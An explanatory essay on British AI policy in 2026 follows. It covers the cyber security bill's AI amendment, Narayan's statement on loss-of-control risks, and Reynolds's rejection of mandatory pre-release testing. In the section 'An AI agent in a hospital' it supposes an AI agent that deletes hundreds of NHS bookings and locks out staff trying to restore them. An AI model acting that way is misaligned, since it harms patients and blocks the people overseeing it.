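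A frontier AI law would not necessarily have hurt growth. Labour had put its pledge in the manifesto's chapter on growth, so in 2024 it evidently did not expect such a law to be harmful. A law aimed at a handful of very large companies would also have left out most of the start-ups in the government's statistic. The industry was divided. In UKTN's *King's Speech: UK AI legislation plans explained* (2024), the chief executive of the software company Luminance feared rigid rules that would soon be out of date, while the investor Ekaterina Almasque thought legislation was needed and could give companies a clear roadmap. Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) argued that the delay was itself eroding investors' trust, because companies could not tell what rules were coming. Lord Holmes has long argued similarly that regulation of the right size helps innovators and investors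 as well as the public. Neither he nor the think tank has shown that the delay lost Britain any particular investment, and ministers did not show that a narrow bill would have done so.

Changes of minister were at most a secondary cause, since both reported postponements happened under Kyle. The bill was already more than a year late when Kendall took over, though she was the minister when the 2026 speech omitted the planned comprehensive bill.

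The Guardian reported in September 2026 that ministers had explored compulsory testing of models before release and that the work had lapsed. So the government had continued for a while to consider the central idea of Kyle's original plan. Because it had not published a draft or consultation, ministers could drop the idea without having to explain themselves to Parliament.

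## What rules for AI developers has Andy Burnham's government pursued?

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where officials had been working on an AI law. Peers asked an urgent question about the closure and pressed the government on its plans and funding for AI and science, as Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Science and innovation went to the business department under Jonathan Reynolds. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, began attending cabinet and made his main announcements through the Cabinet Office. A taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance reports to Burnham on AI policy as a whole.

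Burnham's government has not introduced a bill on frontier AI. Its only attempt to legislate for AI developers is an amendment to a cyber security bill it inherited.

### The bill before the amendment

Labour's 2024 programme included the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Starmer's ministers introduced on 12 November 2025. The bill updates 2018 regulations covering energy, transport, health, drinking water and some digital services. Organisations in those sectors must take "appropriate and proportionate" steps to secure their computer systems and report serious disruption to one of twelve regulators.

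According to the government's factsheet *Summary of the Bill*, updated in June 2026, the bill would extend the rules to data centres, companies that run other organisations' IT, and firms that manage the electricity demand of smart appliances. Regulators could also designate "critical suppliers", companies whose failure would badly damage an essential service. The factsheet's example is a cyber attack in June 2024 on a company that did pathology work for the NHS. Hospitals postponed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, and the attack contributed to a patient's death.

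AI developers were not on the list, though a regulator might have been able to designate one as a critical supplier. Several parliamentarians wanted something more definite. For the Commons report stage, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a clause, printed in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, letting ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. MPs finished with the bill on 16 June without settling the matter, and peers took it up in committee on 1 and 3 September, according to the dates on UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. In a probing amendment published by UK Parliament, Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services covered. Members table probing amendments mainly to make a minister explain the government's position. Another amendment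 would have replaced the twelve regulators with a single Office for Cyber Resilience.

The government rejected the attempts to bring AI developers into the bill. Kidron's wording had an obvious weakness: on its face, it covered a start-up's chatbot as well as a frontier model. It would also have put AI companies under rules written to keep services running rather than to check whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

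The shutdown power was closer to what people worried about frontier AI were asking for, but a British order to a British data centre would not stop a model running in Virginia. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported the related complaint that British firms rely too heavily on foreign technology. Ministers had not dismissed a shutdown power altogether. On 4 September, while the bill was still in committee, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks.

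### Narayan's statement of 12 October

Five weeks later the government said it might put AI into the bill after all. Narayan (2026) said in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that ministers were considering how to strengthen the bill's rules so that "AI cyber and loss of control risks" were better understood and guarded against. Loss of control means an AI system acting on its own in ways that escape human oversight. He said the changes might, for example, deal with identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, and investigating AI incidents so that others could learn from them.

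All three cover services that use AI and what happens after something goes wrong or nearly does. None would require a developer to show that a model was safe before selling it. Narayan did tell developers that day, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This was advice rather than a legal requirement, as Britain had no law on frontier AI.

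Much of the rest of the statement covered what the government could do without a new law. Two pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, and Narayan was extending the work. Officials were drawing up plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. The AI Security Institute was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after several weeks of talks with the companies and the American government "to retain access" to models before release. The talks suggest that this access was not secure and that the institute's work depends heavily on goodwill.

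Narayan (2026) defended this emphasis the same day in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate of four people. He concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. That is fair, and the AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff, is a much better start than four inspectors. But the factory inspectors had laws to enforce, while the institute can test a model only if the developer agrees and can't order the developer to fix what it finds.

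He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

### The amendment of 19 October

The government tabled its amendment a week after the statement. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to let the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them recurring. Secondary legislation would follow to fill in the detail, along with a consultation with industry.

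Smith (2026) described much broader powers in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article for the website UnHerd. Smith wrote that the clause would give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their models. Companies that refused could face sanctions. The bill would reach foreign developers through the rule on critical suppliers. If an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer.

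Smith is right that the bill can reach companies abroad, but it could do so before the amendment. The law firm Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the bill brings companies under the rules if they provide the relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established. A foreign data centre company or IT contractor would be in the same position as a foreign AI developer. Because coverage depends on a connection with a British service, the phrase "powers to regulate AI companies located anywhere in the world" makes the clause sound broader than the route Smith goes on to describe.

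In practice, though, that route could reach nearly every large developer, because hospitals, energy companies and data centres buy from the same few AI companies as everyone else. A regulator would still have to decide that a particular supplier was critical. That would be hard to justify if an electricity company used a chatbot to draft letters, but easy if it used the model to help balance the grid.

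The criticism that ministers would have broad discretion is stronger. Parliament was being asked to approve the power before ministers had consulted on how to use it. Most of what a developer would want to know was left for later, including how serious an incident must be, which tests the government could demand, who would pay for them, and whether it could examine a model before anything had gone wrong. Parliament can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation, so MPs and peers would have little chance to improve these details.

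Smith also complained about the lack of scrutiny, expecting the Lords debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real opportunity for it in either House. Smith was partly right. The government had announced on 12 October that it was considering changes, but Narayan had also promised to work through the proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators affected, and a week was very little time for that. MPs did consider the Lords' amendments on 24 November. They made changes of their own, which the Lords were due to consider on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The two Houses must agree on the whole text before the bill can become law.

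Even then, the rules on critical suppliers and incident reporting would start only when ministers made further regulations, after consulting and giving companies time to adjust. This timetable comes from the June factsheet, which predates the AI amendment.

### An AI agent in a hospital

Suppose an NHS trust in England uses an AI agent, built on an American company's model, to manage appointments and staff rotas. One night, although nobody has hacked anything, the agent resolves a conflict between two rotas by deleting several hundred bookings. It then locks out the staff who try to restore them.

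The existing regulations cover equipment failure and human error as well as attacks, so the trust's duties should apply even without a hacker. Under the bill, the trust would have to notify its regulator, the Department of Health and Social Care, within 24 hours of learning of the incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. It would have to tell the National Cyber Security Centre at the same time. If an outside IT company ran the system, that company would also have to report the incident, and then warn any other customers likely to have been harmed.

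The developer's duties are much less clear. If the health regulator had designated it as a critical supplier, it would have security duties and would have to report incidents. If not, it might have no duty under the original bill, even though its engineers would be best placed to explain the agent's actions. The October amendment is meant to address this gap. According to Smith, it would let the government inspect the developer, test the system and make the company run tests on the model, with sanctions if it refused. The later regulations would have to set how quickly the developer must hand over its records and whether it must disclose near misses at other hospitals.

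A general law on frontier models could apply before the trust bought anything. Under Peter Kyle's plan of February 2024, the government would already have had the results of the developer's safety tests. Those tests might have shown that agents built on the model sometimes delete records when they can't satisfy conflicting instructions. If the law also included a power to stop a release, a regulator could have insisted that the developer fix the problem before releasing the model.

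Tests before release would not catch everything. An agent may behave well in a laboratory and badly in a hospital with incompatible booking systems, so Britain would still need the investigation powers. But the cyber bill protects only certain services, and Narayan explained in a July letter to MPs why it leaves out the food sector. If the same agent disrupted a supermarket chain's deliveries, the supermarket would have no duty under the bill to report it, and the government would have a much weaker basis for questioning the developer. A frontier law would cover the model regardless of who used it, and could also cover a dangerous model that its developer used only internally.

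### The case for a law, and Reynolds's answer

The Commons business committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, asked for a law of this general kind on 18 November. Its report *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* identified ten gaps in the existing arrangements and called for a regulator able to stop a model. That power goes well beyond the October amendment as either the government or Smith described it. Powers to investigate incidents or even demand tests are of limited use if the company can keep selling the model whatever the tests show.

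Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, also supported testing. She called in a speech for testing before release to become the norm, which would not necessarily require a law.

Reynolds rejected a legal duty on 6 December, in a BBC interview reported by Constantin (2026) in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*. He said independent testing before release should stay voluntary, because a country that took a legal step might find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He argued that no single country could pass such a law alone and that much of the AI race was between the United States and China. He also thought that having rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

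Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

On the legal question, Byrne is plainly right. Parliament regularly sets terms for foreign products. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, for example, a foreign carmaker needs British authorisation before its self-driving cars can use British roads. The cyber bill also sets terms for foreign suppliers of essential services, so it is hard for a member of this government to argue that a single country can't regulate them. Reynolds has a better argument if he means that Britain could pass the law but would regret it.

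Companies seem unlikely to stay away from the UK altogether, though they might delay the few models that matter most. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States. The figure was 11% in the European Union, which has binding rules for the developers of powerful models. So even under a much heavier law than the one Labour promised in 2024, Europeans got the large majority of models on time. The comparison is crude, because it counts minor updates and major new models alike, other laws may have caused some of the delays, and the EU is a far bigger market for a company to give up.

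Such a delay could be costly. Britain's own government now uses frontier AI to repair its software, and attackers will use the best models they can get. Smith points out that the country has no general-purpose developer of its own to fall back on. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it.)

The AI Security Institute's early access to models is a separate problem, and probably the more serious one for Reynolds's critics. Officials fear that the institute could lose that access if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. This is plausible, because a company may show an unfinished model to scientists who can only advise it, but be more guarded if their findings could lead to a ban. The institute's tests are valuable. It found, for example, that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours.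 But if companies can end the testing whenever Britain considers a law they dislike, the voluntary arrangement gives them a good deal of influence over British law. A statutory duty would at least give the institute a right to test any model sold in the country, though perhaps later than it does now and with less candour from the developer.

Reynolds was answering a proposal for a standing duty on every frontier developer before release. He did not reject the October amendment, and the two positions are compatible if ministers intend to use the new power only where a model supports an essential service. The two positions are harder to reconcile with Narayan's warning in October that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks. Voluntary testing lets the government check the companies' work only for as long as the companies allow it.

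### The G20 plan

Burnham plans to seek a global agreement on AI through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. In his October speech, Narayan said that the prime minister had made AI "a central focus" of the presidency. He argued that no country can keep out the effects of increasingly capable models with its own laws, because developers distribute them openly and anyone can download them. The AI Security Institute would help to shape common technical standards, and that afternoon it published a first list of areas where it wanted progress.

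The G20 is a sensible place to try because its members include the United States, China, the European Union and India. A rule that bound all of them would remove most of Reynolds's objection, since a developer could hardly withhold its models from every large market at once. However, the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. Each government would still have to pass its own law, so even after a successful agreement, Parliament would have to consider a British bill again.

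An international agreement to limit frontier models would also be difficult to get. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025, which would have committed them to much less. Governments that regard AI as a race will want proof that their rivals are keeping to the rules. Narayan said in his statement that managing the risks might increasingly depend on independent checks of developers' claims about their systems. He said the government would explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help with such checks, and promised more details in the coming months.
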